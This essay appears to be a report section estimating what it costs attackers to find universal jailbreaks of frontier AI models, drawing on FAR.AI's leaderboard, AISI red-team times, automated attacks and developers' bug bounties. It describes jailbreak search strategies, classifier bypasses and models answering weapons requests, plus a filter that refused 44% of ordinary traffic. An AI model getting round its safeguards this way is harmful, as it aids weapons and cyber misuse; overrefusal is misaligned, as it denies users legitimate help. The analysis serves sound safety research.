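Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of the candidates pass the screening, one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, and the redundancy factor is 3. A candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average, which cost about 64 cents. Fifty candidates cost about $32, and multiplying by the redundancy factor brings the total to about $96. An attacker who skipped the screening and tested every candidate on 103 requests would spend about $773.

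The redundancy factor is the hardest part of the formula to justify. FAR.AI reasons that distinct weaknesses are easier to find than many versions of the same one, but its hypothetical attacker draws at random from a fixed pool. If 30 of the 1,500 candidates work, he will try about 50 before he finds one, whether or not the 30 resemble each other, so his expected cost in the example is $32. The factor makes more sense for attackers who have to build their own pool. If all 30 successes depend on one technique, an attacker who doesn't know it may find nothing.

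### When no candidate works

The formula breaks down if no candidate works, because the number of candidates per success becomes infinite. FAR.AI then reports a lower bound.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 candidates, each with the same chance p of working, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% if p is 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%, and that a success takes more than 333 candidates on average. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on p is three divided by the number of failures. For FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates, the limit is 0.2%, or one in 500.

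This kind of bound depends on the tester's budget as well as the model's strength. If FAR.AI had tested 15,000 candidates and found nothing, it would have reported a bound ten times as high for the same model.

The bound also applies to the average attacker, although FAR.AI describes it as the least that an attacker will have to spend. If one candidate in 500 works, someone who tries only 50 has almost a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent draws. FAR.AI's candidates share many techniques, and a person picked a third of them, so 1,500 failures are probably weaker evidence than 1,500 independent ones.

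### Results by model and domain

The table gives the expected cost of finding the first universal jailbreak, for an attacker who screens the candidates and for one who doesn't.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |
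| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology, and these cost a few hundred dollars or less if the attacker screens. The order of the models didn't change when FAR.AI varied the assumptions, such as the number of screening requests or the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

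Some requests didn't need a jailbreak. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 most technical requests, including seven of the 36 about radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so once, and Claude Fable 5 never did. Getting a harmful answer from Grok to any of those 15 requests cost no more than sending the request ten times.

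### The average jailbreak and the first one

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), gives lower figures, with a universal jailbreak costing about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calculated these averages by dividing what it had spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks it had found, 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini. If the averages cover all domains together, FAR.AI spent about $26,000 on Grok and $69,000 on Gemini.

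The expected cost of the first jailbreak is more relevant to an attacker than the average cost across 448 jailbreaks, since he doesn't need that many. For Grok, the expected cost of the first is between $102 and $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found any, or two to four times the average.

The two measures even give different results for where Grok is weakest. The average cost of a cyber jailbreak was $24, which FAR.AI presents as the lowest of any domain, but the expected cost of the first one was $206, the highest of the four. The most likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were versions of the same attack, which would lower the average but have little effect in the formula. However, the press release describes all 448 as "distinct".

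FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further and claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The results don't support this. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and the $58 is an average over several domains, not the price of one attack that works in all of them.

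FAR.AI also describes the cost gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but this compares a lower bound on the cost of the first jailbreak with an average over hundreds of jailbreaks. If both figures are the expected cost of the first jailbreak, the strongest models cost an attacker who screens 69 to 139 times as much as Grok and 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. Without screening, they cost 15 to 20 times as much as Grok and two to eight times as much as Gemini. All of these ratios are minimums, because only a lower bound is known for the strongest models.

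### Why biology held

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to have much stronger filters for biology than for other subjects. Without a jailbreak, Gemini's system blocked 97% of the technical biology requests and all of the more plainly worded ones, but none of the requests about explosives or hacking. Grok's system blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and less than 10% in the other domains except chemistry. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every request in all five domains.

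FAR.AI's automated judge may also have contributed. The researchers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had missed 24% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold.

That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. The judge also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, but FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there, so the judge probably missed partly helpful answers more often than complete ones. The biology estimate rests on only 60 answers. The filters are the more convincing explanation, but an expert who read the biology answers might well have found a jailbreak that the judge rejected.

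### Why the bound is always $14,200

The bound is the same for all four models and both kinds of attacker, even though the formula includes the price per attempt and developers charge different prices. FAR.AI's own spending seems to confirm the price difference. It ran the same 1,500 candidates against Grok and Gemini, and Gemini apparently cost more than twice as much, even though fewer candidates can have reached the later, larger tests against it. If FAR.AI had calculated a separate bound for each model, the two biology bounds should differ. It probably used one price, or one fixed ceiling, for all four models.

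Screening should make an even bigger difference. Suppose the bound assumes that an attacker tests 500 candidates on 103 requests each. That is 51,500 attempts, which cost $14,200 at about 28 cents each. An attacker who screens would drop a hopeless candidate after eight requests. If none of the 500 candidates passed the screen, the attacker would make only 4,000 attempts and spend about $1,100.

The published bound hardly changed when FAR.AI varied the number of screening requests from zero to 30, staying between $13,900 and $14,200. So small a change would make sense if nearly every candidate passed the screening, but that can't be true of models on which no candidate worked.

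For an attacker who screens, the lower bound on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be closer to $1,100 than to $14,200. The gap to Grok would then be at least 5- to 11-fold instead of 69- to 139-fold. This estimate depends on the guess of 28 cents per attempt. It doesn't change the main finding that 1,500 candidates produced universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two, but it is a good reason not to quote $14,200 as the price of breaking either of the strongest models.

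### What the dollar figures leave out

FAR.AI cautions that its figures show how hard a jailbreak is to find, "not a price anyone would pay on a market", and that they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without the tools would first have to collect the techniques, write the software that combines them and build a judge, and the formula includes none of this work. FAR.AI found some of the techniques on public forums and thinks anyone could locate those in about 15 minutes, but the rest of the work would take much longer.

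The cost estimates don't account for expertise either, although it made a large difference. The 1,000 random candidates produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, while the red-teamer's 500 produced 385, about 12 times as many per candidate. For Gemini, the ratio was about 26. Because the estimates pool the two groups, someone who could only combine techniques at random would have to try about five times as many candidates for Grok as they suggest, and about nine times as many for Gemini. An expert would need fewer than the estimates suggest, but the expert's time would cost money.

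The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts the developer closes. The $96 in the example above pays for about 1,900 attempts. If the developer blocked 1,800 of them and closed a $20 account for every ten blocked attempts, the lost accounts would add $3,600 to the attacker's cost.

FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct, only whether they were detailed and relevant, so any jailbreak tax would come on top.

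The omissions above make a jailbreak look cheaper than it would be for most attackers, but the most important omission, adaptive attacks, makes it look more expensive. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, some with a scripted follow-up message. FAR.AI's Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not run the hardest possible test.

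Tests by the technology company Cisco suggest that a model's resistance to fixed attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to adaptive ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports the results for 15 closed models. Single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only a few percent of the time, but attackers who adapted over a conversation succeeded nearly 25% of the time. The rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. It fell for Amazon's models, one of which had the lowest rate in conversations, at about 8%. The tests measured success on individual requests and didn't look for universal jailbreaks, so they can't be used to update the estimated cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

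The security company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been far too expensive for 1,500 candidates and hundreds of requests. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak doesn't face the expense of searching on that scale.

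## Jailbreak cost in hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the kind of adaptive search that FAR.AI left out. Its red-teamers keep changing their attack until they find a universal jailbreak, and AISI measures the safeguards by how long this takes. The measure includes only the time spent finding the jailbreak.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Finding one took 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

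The two jailbreaks worked about equally well but differed in how long the expert took to find them. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it can measure how long strong safeguards take to break, whereas FAR.AI's fixed attacks gave only a lower bound. The jailbroken models' answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax also seems small. But the 40-fold comparison is based on how often the model complied, and AISI cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

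Xander Davies, whose team does this work, presented the same two attack times in a talk in December 2025. He said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak. He also called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

### A known attack and a new one

The first jailbreak took only 10 minutes because the expert used a publicly known attack, while the second required inventing a new one, so the ratio reflects both the strength of the safeguards and what attackers already knew.

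If nobody had published the first attack and the expert had needed two hours to invent it, the newer system would have taken 3.5 times as long to jailbreak as the older one, without any change to either system's safeguards. If someone posted the seven-hour jailbreak online, most of the improvement would disappear until the developer fixed the flaw.

The 40-fold ratio is still informative. Real attackers can use public jailbreaks too, so a developer that blocks those jailbreaks removes the quickest way in. By Schechter's definition, the older system's cost to break was about 10 minutes of work. But the ratio is a poor measure of how much better the newer system's filters are at stopping previously unseen attacks.

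It also rests on one pair of systems and one time for each. Luck matters a lot in a search like this. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, however long the search has already lasted. If the average search takes m hours, the chance of finishing within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/m)

Under this assumption, a single seven-hour search is consistent with an average of 2.3 to 136 hours (a 90% confidence interval). The ratio of two single search times is even less certain. It will be wrong by a factor of more than 19 one time in ten, so an observed ratio of 42 is consistent with a true ratio of about 2 to 800. Ten searches of each system would narrow that range to roughly 20 to 90.

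Real searches probably vary less than this, because some of the work takes a predictable amount of time. The newer system was very likely harder to jailbreak, but two searches are far too few to justify a figure as precise as "40 times harder".

### Differences between providers, subjects and types of access

Davies also compared models that were available at the same time. The table adds his figures to the comparison above.

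| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | 10 |

The second row helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. A developer's report may show that a model resists attacks very well, and people then quickly post toxic answers from it on social media. Davies pointed out that both can be true, because the developer has invested in protecting a narrow set of subjects and the posts are about other subjects.

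Some filters look for only one kind of misuse and don't block the rest. AISI adds that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since the developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary customers. Coverage is uneven even within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

As for the third row, providers differ in how much they spend on building and testing defences, and in which of their models get the best ones. An attacker who could use either model would choose the one that takes 30 minutes to jailbreak. The five hours needed to jailbreak the other provider's model would matter only if that model could do something he needed that the less well-defended one couldn't.

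Open-weight models are the easiest to attack because their users can remove the safeguards. Davies gave no time for these attacks, but AISI describes them as very fast, about as quick as attacks on poorly defended hosted models or subject areas. Hosted models can have a milder version of this problem if the developer lets customers retrain them or use them without some of the filters.

### Skill, access and the stopping rule

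AISI's times belong to people who have attacked models from most of the leading developers for two years. They start each test with techniques that a newcomer would have to learn or invent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the same point about the company's outside testers, many of whom carry methods and knowledge over from one model to the next. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.)

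Suppose a team spends 100 hours developing a technique on older models, then six hours adapting it to a new one. The system card would report six hours, but a newcomer without access to the technique might need 106. Six hours is the right number for Schechter, who wanted the lowest cost to anyone, but 106 is more relevant to someone worried about amateurs.

Access can also shorten the search. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, its red-teamers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and they could immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees little more than a refusal. AISI's team presumably didn't have to replace closed accounts either. Its estimate of the model's security was deliberately pessimistic, like the estimates from safe testers who work with blueprints.

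The time a jailbreak takes can depend more on what counts as success than on skill or access. AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within a few hours. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it then needed about two more days to extend the jailbreak to multi-step tasks. Even then the jailbreak worked only sometimes, and the team couldn't reliably get the model to finish a long task. A reliable jailbreak would have taken longer, but how much longer is unknown.

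Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of red-teaming, some of it by AISI, had found no universal jailbreak for the company's new models. This is consistent with AISI having jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks, including the long ones, and AISI's attack had not done that by the time of the release. Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so two teams can report the same number of hours for very different achievements.

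### Hours reported in 2026

AISI's red-team posts since February 2026 appear from their titles to cover other subjects, such as cheating in evaluations and GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The newer jailbreak times come from developers' system cards. In the table, "Fable 5 safeguards" refers to tests done mostly on Claude Opus 4.8, a different model with very similar protections.

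| Target | Testers | Goal | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | AISI | universal cyber jailbreak | 6 hours | success |
| Claude Fable 5, June | AISI | single cyber exchanges | a few hours | success |
| Claude Fable 5, June | AISI | multi-step cyber tasks | about 2 more days | partial success |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June | Trajectory Labs | an exploit for the Firefox browser | 5 days to adapt an earlier attack | success on this task |
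| Fable 5 safeguards, June | Trajectory Labs | universal cyber jailbreak | about 5 days | none found |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June | 10a Labs | creating ransomware | about 20 hours | failure |
| GPT-5.6, July | AISI | universal cyber jailbreak | often within hours | success in every round |

These times all concern cyberattacks rather than biology, so they can't extend the series that began with 10 minutes and seven hours. They also aren't easy to compare with each other. AISI said its times for Fable 5 don't measure the model's relative robustness, because the testing period was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

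These figures may not use the same units. OpenAI reports six hours of expert red-teaming for GPT-5.5, which is a measure of work. AISI jailbroke Fable 5 "within a few hours of access", which is a measure of elapsed time. If three people worked together for three hours, the jailbreak took nine hours of expert work.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with software tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but an error in the version it provided prevented AISI from checking the final configuration. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before these changes, and the version customers received may have been harder to break.

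AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The fixes made those particular jailbreaks harder to use, but apparently did not make new ones much harder to find, at least for experts with inside information.

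Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It is unusual for a developer to state a target in attacker time. The results mostly fit that target if success means a universal jailbreak for long tasks, but clearly miss it if a single answer counts. Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful cyber requests and none worked, so the 10-minute method that worked on the older system in AISI's comparison probably doesn't work on Fable 5.

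Failed attempts are harder to interpret. The 20 hours 10a Labs spent on ransomware are only a lower bound for one team using established techniques. The roughly 1,000 hours spent on Anthropic's public bug bounty are not equivalent to 1,000 hours by AISI's experts, who had more freedom in how they attacked.

Claude Opus 5 came out after these tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards match Fable 5's except for a looser rule on source-code vulnerabilities, so jailbreaking it probably takes roughly as long as jailbreaking Fable 5 did.

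### What the hours cost in dollars

AISI doesn't publish what its experts' time costs, so converting their hours to dollars requires assuming a wage. The highest rate below is $250 an hour, based on the $2,000 per eight-hour day assumed earlier for exploit developers.

| Assumed hourly rate | 10 minutes | 7 hours | Five 8-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $8 | $350 | $2,000 |
| $100 | $17 | $700 | $4,000 |
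| $250 | $42 | $1,750 | $10,000 |

At $100 an hour, the seven-hour jailbreak costs $700. That is a little more than the $102 to $581 that FAR.AI calculated for attackers who screen their attempts on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But FAR.AI counted only usage fees, while the $700 covers only labour.

FAR.AI put the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, at over $14,200. That would pay for 142 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, or 57 hours at $250, but AISI's experts often needed only hours. They had inside information, and OpenAI tried to block their jailbreaks before the launch, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. Even so, it seems doubtful that a skilled attacker who adapts to each refusal would have to spend $14,200.

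Automation can replace much of this labour. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) describes an automated attack that, according to AISI, found universal jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against GPT-5's input filter. Seven hours of work would cost more than $330 at any wage above about $47 an hour.

Those prices probably leave out much of the attacker's cost. The $330 attack took 660,000 queries. If a developer blocked half of them and closed a $20 account for every ten blocked queries, the attacker would lose $660,000 worth of accounts. Someone also has to set up the attack and adapt it to each new target. Trajectory Labs spent its five unsuccessful days trying to apply this technique to the Fable 5 safeguards, and got only some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks. At $100 an hour, one person's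 work for those five days would cost $4,000, about 12 times the advertised price, without producing a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was much larger. It used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. With the best jailbreak found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's experts found working jailbreaks for the same family of models at a tiny fraction of that cost. However, OpenAI was trying to find as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker can stop at the first.

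## Rewards and black-market prices for jailbreaks

Developers also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Between 2024 and 2026, the highest reward that Anthropic or OpenAI offered for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 to $50,000. These rewards are the closest the AI industry has come to the advertised rewards Schechter proposed for software. By his reasoning, an unclaimed reward sets a lower bound on the cost to break. Whether this holds for jailbreaks depends on who may enter, what they have to sign and whether outsiders learn the result.

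### Anthropic's first bounty

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the company's unreleased safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. About 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get one of Anthropic's models, protected by filters, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and the reward grew with the number of questions answered.

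None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the test system let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Almost $3,000 of that went to participants who filled in surveys about their working hours.

Sharma and colleagues used those surveys and the usage logs to estimate that the participants worked 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the rewards came to about $19 an hour. The rule of thumb used for FAR.AI's bound implies that, after 4,720 hours without a success, these participants would need more than about 1,570 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that is more than about $157,000, or about ten times the top reward. The hours are much more informative than the unclaimed $15,000, although a newcomer's hour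 counts the same as an expert's.

The safeguard that resisted jailbreaks so well was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Sharma and colleagues also think the best reports mostly exploited the grading instead of getting past the filters, which could earn a participant the reward without producing the working instructions an attacker needs.

### The public challenge of February 2025

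Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, describes eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company offered no prize at first, but after two days it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

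Nobody passed all the levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes plus $25,000 for the two other finishers, $55,000 in total. Together, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

The table divides those totals by the number of successes. The last column assumes that an hour of work is worth $100.

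| What counts as a success | Successes | Hours per success | Prize money per success | Labour per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing all eight levels | 4 | 925 | $13,750 | $92,500 |
| Universal jailbreak, including the borderline one | 2 | 1,850 | $27,500 | $185,000 |
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | $55,000 | $370,000 |

The bottom row rests on a single success. If every hour of work had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, one success in 3,700 hours would be consistent with an average of 780 to 72,000 hours per jailbreak. That assumption is also doubtful, because all four finishers needed most of the week and had probably spent the earlier days learning how the filters behaved.

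The winners spent far less than 3,700 hours. The two of them could have worked at most 336 hours in total that week, even without sleep. If each worked ten hours a day, they spent 140 hours, worth $14,000 at the assumed rate, and made a profit on the $20,000 prize. Schechter's measure includes failed searches, but only those of whoever can search most cheaply, and many of the 339 participants were never likely to win. The cost to break was therefore probably well below $370,000, though we can't tell how far below from one team's result, which depended partly on luck.

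The cost could also have been higher than the $20,000 prize that was claimed. The $55,000 comes to $15 per hour worked, and the two advertised prizes alone come to $8 per hour. People had also been attacking the model for two days before there was any money to win. Many of them presumably took part for fun or reputation, and a criminal who had to hire them would have paid much more than the prize.

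Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although normally it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Anthropic's later programmes

In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for jailbreaks of the updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The test was by invitation and ended on 18 May. Four days later, the company moved the participants to its new model, Claude Opus 4. In a report that month, Anthropic said that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had remedies available.

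*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four filter systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it answered at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it answered all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find one |
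|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (serious) |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (serious) |

At $100 an hour, the four universal jailbreaks of the previous generation took $2,700 worth of work each, about a tenth of the smallest top reward. That figure includes only the work of people who succeeded. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that finding one would take more than about 580 hours on average, or $58,000 worth of work.

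The final system also had the fewest attempts against it. If it had been as weak as the previous generation, participants would have found 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. For the two-stage filter, the same calculation gives an average of 3.3 and only a 4% chance of finding none, so the absence of claims looks like much better evidence there.

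But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools, but they don't say what it cost. It may have cost more than the $35,000 reward, in which case Schechter's bound would still hold. Even so, the bounty hunters' 569,000 attempts had given no indication that outside experts could find such jailbreaks.

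Anthropic has run the bounty continuously since then. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that elicits detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants receive free access to a copy of the latest protected model. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic grades their reports at its sole discretion.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

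OpenAI's offers began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. The *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several. An attacker wouldn't care how many prompts he needed, so the smaller prize may be more relevant. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made the same offer a month later.

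In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 to the first person to find a jailbreak, this time for five questions and only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 counted.

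The doubling doesn't show that jailbreaks had become twice as hard to find. OpenAI didn't give that as the reason, and it may simply have wanted more people to apply. The reward also doesn't indicate how hard it is to find jailbreaks on other subjects. The bounty doesn't cover cyberattacks, for example, and AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its open programme for safety problems and refers people who find them to the private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The company pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for ordinary software flaws, as Pogorelec reports.

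Some of the conditions make winning the prize harder than carrying out a real attack. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a jailbreak had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation to qualify for the $25,000. A real attacker may be satisfied with getting answers even if he then loses his account.

### Gray Swan's contests

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete for prize money by attacking AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the latest one opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack an AI agent working for someone else by planting instructions in material the agent will read, which is a different kind of attack from the jailbreaks discussed so far.

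A prize pool is weaker evidence of attacker cost than a reward per jailbreak, because sponsors set the total before anyone knows how many working attacks contestants will find. A $300,000 pool comes to $3,000 per attack if contestants find 100, and $30 if they find 10,000.

Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, tested chatbots. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. These rough times are Fredrikson's recollections, and his company sells this kind of testing.

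Fredrikson also says that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill. The most successful contestant in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If people from non-technical professions drop out, rewards may have to rise to keep the same number of testers, and more rewards may go unclaimed even if the models get no safer.

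### What an unclaimed reward would prove

Schechter's lower bound rests on five assumptions. The one about publicity probably holds, since Anthropic's first bounty alone drew 800 applications, but the other four are less certain.

Both standing programmes restrict who can enter. The people best able to find a jailbreak may also have no interest in the money. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 in usage fees, less than 1% of a $35,000 reward, but government testers presumably don't enter bounties. The February challenge was open to everyone and produced a universal jailbreak within a week, while Anthropic's first bounty produced none in two months. The two tests used different questions, so open entry may not explain the difference.

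OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires an existing ChatGPT account, so reporting isn't anonymous. A finder must also accept the company's verdict on her work. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic will pay the full $35,000, and otherwise expects nothing, the reward is worth $17,500 to her. If the non-disclosure agreement also prevents a publication that she values at $10,000, the reward's value to her falls to $7,500. An unclaimed $35,000 reward would then show only that she can't find a jailbreak for less than $7,500.

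Paying only the first finder weakens the bound further. Suppose five teams could each find a universal jailbreak with $6,000 worth of work, and each expects a one-in-five chance of finishing first. A $25,000 prize is worth an average of $5,000 to each team, which is less than the work costs, so no team starts. The prize goes unclaimed even though it is more than four times the cost of a jailbreak. If one team does win, the other four have no financial reason to report what they find. Anthropic avoids this problem by paying for every new universal jailbreak. In its July announcement, OpenAI no longer limits the reward to the first finder, but it doesn't promise to pay every finder.

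Outsiders can't check how quickly the companies repair a jailbreak, or even whether a reward is still unclaimed. Anthropic doesn't list the number of rewards paid on the page for its standing bounty, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000. The people who find jailbreaks for these programs have signed nondisclosure agreements.

### Finders without a safe way to report

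Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that this system discourages honest finders. Looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules, and the legal protection companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe how they got it.

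OpenAI and Anthropic do accept reports, but their agreements bind the finder to secrecy indefinitely. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is needed until a developer has fixed the flaw, but they think the agreements now mainly protect the companies' reputations. They quote a potential entrant to the GPT-5.5 bounty who said signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask."

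Anthropic offers looser terms in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which it opened after the US government cut off access to the model. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, calls the programme a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it pays nothing. If they are right, the programme can't set a lower bound in dollars on the cost of a jailbreak, however few reports arrive.

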